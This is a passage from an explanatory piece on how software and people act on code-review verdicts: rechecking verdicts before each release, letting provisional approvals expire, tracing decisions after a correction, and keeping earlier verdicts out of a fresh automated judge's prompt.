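A favourable verdict also does not guarantee that a note is true. Columbia Journalism Review concluded that AI notes were not obviously better or worse than human ones, and found many that were inaccurate or lacked important context. Readers who study a note's status can tell from the word "currently" that it may change, but someone who read the note yesterday and does not return to the post will not learn from that word that the note has since disappeared.

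### Software that acts on verdicts

Programs also act on verdicts, and a program that has stored "accept" will keep using it until something makes it check again. HL7's *Resource DiagnosticReport*, the draft format for a medical report, warns developers that the status changes the meaning of other fields. The format also has fields for the reason for the status, the time of each version and the earlier reports that the new one replaces. A verdict on code needs all of these, plus the exact versions of the code and request it applies to.

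Before the payment company's release tool acts on an "accept", it should check that:

- no later verdict has replaced this one
- the code is identical to the code that the reviewer judged
- the verdict has not expired
- the notice permits the action, such as sending 1% of payments through the new code

The tool should make these checks each time it acts. If it stores its own copy of the verdict for a day, it may keep releasing faulty code for a day after the correction.

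An expiry date keeps a provisional verdict from becoming permanent because everyone forgot about it. If 1 July passes without a review, the "accept" should lapse to "cannot yet be determined", and the tool should alert the person responsible and stop any expansion beyond 1%. The tool need not switch the change off automatically, since a missed review isn't evidence of a fault, but the company may prefer to do so if the change could cause serious harm.

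When a verdict changes, the company also has to find the decisions that depended on it. This is easy if the company recorded the verdict's number with each decision, but slow and difficult otherwise.

| Decision based on "accept" | Action after the correction |
|---|---|
| The release tool sent 1% of payments through the new code | Switch the code off immediately |
| The refunds team copied the code despite the notice | Alert the team and review its copy |
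| A dashboard counted the change as a success for the agent | Recalculate the agent's acceptance rate |
| A training set included the change as a good example | Remove it and list the models already trained on it |
| Customer support told callers that they could not have paid twice | Correct the guidance and contact those callers |

Only the first and third actions are safe to automate fully. The refunds team may have added its own check for duplicates, in which case removing the code without asking could do more damage than leaving it. The company should therefore mark such decisions for review, have the owner of each one confirm that the review has happened, and treat any unanswered message as unread.

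A later judge should not see the old verdict, because stored labels can influence automated judges even when the labels are wrong. This conflicts with the advice to repeat the first verdict in a correction, but that advice is for people who saw the verdict. A judge starting afresh has not seen it and gains nothing from the reminder. The company should store the evidence separately from the verdicts and build the judge's prompt only from the evidence.

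Leaving out the "verdict" field won't remove every trace of the first verdict. A comment in the code may read "approved on 1 June", and the status "corrected" implies that the first verdict was wrong. A search tool may also retrieve the notice while the judge looks for information about the bank. A program should check the prompt for status labels, approval comments and links to earlier notices before sending it. Engineers should also read a sample, because a remark such as "we already went through this with the last version" contains none of the obvious words.
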